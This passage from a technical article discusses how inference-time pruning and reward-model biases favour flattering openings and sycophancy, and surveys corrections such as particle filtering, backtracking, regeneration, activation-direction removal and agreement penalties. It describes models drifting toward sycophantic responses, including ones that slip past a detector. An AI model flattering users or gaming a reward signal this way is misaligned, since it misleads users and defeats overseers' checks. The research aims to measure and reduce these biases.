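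The bigger advantage comes in later rounds, if the filter weights candidates by the *change* in their score, $e^{\beta(X_2-X_1)}$, instead of the score itself. A bonus that has faded by the end then counts against the candidates that received it, and their share falls back to about 30%. Weighting by the change is the standard way to keep a particle filter targeting the final reward, and ordinary pruning has no equivalent. This correction is only approximate in a small pool, and it fails if an early round has already removed every candidate without praise. Giannone and colleagues tested particle filtering on mathematics problems and did not measure style.

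Randomness can help even when the scores are perfect. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where search aimed at the highest reward finds less reward than sampling, although both use the exact tilted value. The paper also shows that beam search can fail even with exact scores.

In an invented example, half the candidates begin with prefix A, and every continuation of A has a tilted value of 10. The other half begin with prefix B. One in a hundred continuations of B has a tilted value of 900 and the rest have values near zero, so the average for B is 9. A search that keeps the top half keeps only A, and with $\beta=1$ it always ends with a reward of 2.3. Sampling in proportion to tilted value chooses B 47% of the time, and then uses the exact values of later prefixes to reach the rare ending, which has a reward of 6.8. Its average reward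 is 4.4, almost twice the 2.3 from keeping the top half.

#### Going back

Rohatgi and colleagues were mainly concerned with inaccurate scores. They show that small errors add up when a system uses the scores to choose every token. Suppose two tokens are equally good at each position, but the scorer overrates any prefix that ends in the first one by 10%. The system then picks that token 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This raises its expected count by about one standard deviation over 400 tokens and by nearly five over 10,000, so the distribution of long texts is far from the correct one. They also describe a scorer that is always one token late. It can't help choose the next token, but it does show when the previous one was a mistake, which is useful only if the system can remove that token.

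VGB treats generation as a random walk on a tree of prefixes, where each move either adds a piece of text or deletes the last piece. Deletion becomes more likely when a prefix scores higher than its continuations do on average, as happens after an overrated opening. In the long run, finished responses appear in the correct proportions for their final rewards, even if the scores for unfinished text are wrong. In principle, a front-loaded trait would therefore slow the walk without changing how often it returns each response.

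The obstacle is time, because an undirected walk needs about $H^2$ moves to cross a path of $H$ tokens, or 160,000 moves for a 400-token response. A practical version would have to add and delete longer blocks. Rohatgi and colleagues found that VGB beat simpler sampling methods at writing balanced brackets and Python test cases. They did not try it on chat responses, and VGB aims to produce a representative sample of good responses, not the single best one.

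#### Rewriting part of a response

*Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) saves some candidates from elimination by rewriting part of them. The method keeps roughly the top half of a batch, discards the bottom 30%, and repairs the rest. To repair a candidate, it keeps everything before the first drop in reward and regenerates what follows with more randomness. The new version continues only if it ranks high enough.

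Let $p_H$ be the fraction kept at once, $p_M$ the fraction sent for repair, and $\rho$ the chance that a repair succeeds. Compared with discarding everything that isn't good enough, the method needs fewer samples by a factor of

$$1+\rho\,\frac{p_M}{p_H}.$$

In a test on MATH-500, 52.5% of candidates passed at once and 14.8% were repaired, all successfully, so the formula gives 1.28. Success here means a high rank from the reward model, so the formula measures how efficiently the method finds high-scoring candidates. The method was more accurate than Speculative Rejection when little computation was available, and it matched the accuracy of best-of-N with substantially fewer tokens.

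This remedy looks unhelpful and possibly harmful for the bias towards pleasing openings. It still eliminates slow starters in the bottom 30%. The candidates it repairs keep their openings and lose their endings, but the openings are the part to replace if the reward model overrates them. For example, a response might begin by validating the user and then explain that the user is mistaken. If the reward drops at that point, the method will rewrite the correction.

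Pu and colleagues warn that regeneration writes new text in the direction the reward model prefers, whereas best-of-N only selects among responses the language model would have written anyway. They advise against using regeneration with a reward model that nobody has audited on the relevant kind of prompt.

### Correct the reward itself

The remaining remedies change the score. Fein and colleagues remove a trait from the reward model's internal activations. To find the direction for hedging, they average the activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", subtract the average for the same answers stated directly, and scale the result to a unit vector $p$. They then remove that component from every activation $h$ before the model computes its reward:

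$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p .$$

The method reduced the penalty on hedging in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models still preferred the direct answer on questions they ranked correctly, but now preferred the hedged answer on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The method needs only a modest set of paired examples and adds almost no computation to scoring.

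Fein and colleagues also tested their length-bias correction with best-of-64. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They didn't test the hedging correction with best-of-N, or any of the corrections on prefixes. A direction learned from complete answers may not fit partial ones, so a pruning system should probably use one learned from answers cut off at the points where it decides which candidates to keep.

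#### A penalty for agreement

Removing a direction failed for agreement, because it also removed the reward for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from responses that agree with a user's *false* belief. They derived it for reinforcement learning, which multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average $e^{\beta r}$ with agreement to the average without it. A penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the odds stay unchanged when

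$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac1\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

If the ratio is 2 and 40% of the original model's responses agree with the mistake, training would raise this to 57%. With $\beta=1$, a penalty of 0.69 keeps it at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase. Since a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, they also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average, though it will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

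The proof assumes a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. This is the hard part, because agreement is often implicit and a system that selects strongly against a detector will end up choosing sycophantic responses that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* as evidence that the approach works. In that work, a penalty based on signs of sycophancy inside the reward model reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models. This is encouraging, but it is also important to know whether the models still agreed with users who were right.

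Pruning needs a different penalty because its aim is to match best-of-N. The penalty should remove only the part of a trait's advantage that won't last, which is its prefix tilt minus its final tilt, both in standard deviations. Praise that helps only early would lose its whole bonus of 0.5, while a safety warning that helps equally at both stages would lose nothing. The system would apply this correction only at the cuts, not in the final choice. Nobody appears to have tried this. It also can't help responses whose merit comes last, because it can't credit a verdict that hasn't been written yet. In addition, 48 tokens may not be enough to tell whether a response will agree.

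#### One correction can feed another bias

Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can strengthen another. In their experiment, a length penalty made a model overconfident. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the true quality of every response is known. The difference appears only in the responses that the system selects or learns to write after the correction. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had succeeded.

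Correcting one bias in pruning can also worsen another when traits tend to occur together. Suppose 30% of candidates contain praise, and 20% of those are overconfident, compared with 60% of the rest. Overconfident candidates then make up 48% of the pool. A penalty on praise that overshoots, leaving praise in only 15% of survivors, would raise the overconfident share of survivors to 54%, even if the reward model's scores did not depend on confidence. The penalty would still pass a test that measured only praise.

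Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction with at least two language models, under best-of-N or further training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For pruning, that means repeating the replay audit after every correction, with labels for traits the correction was not meant to change.
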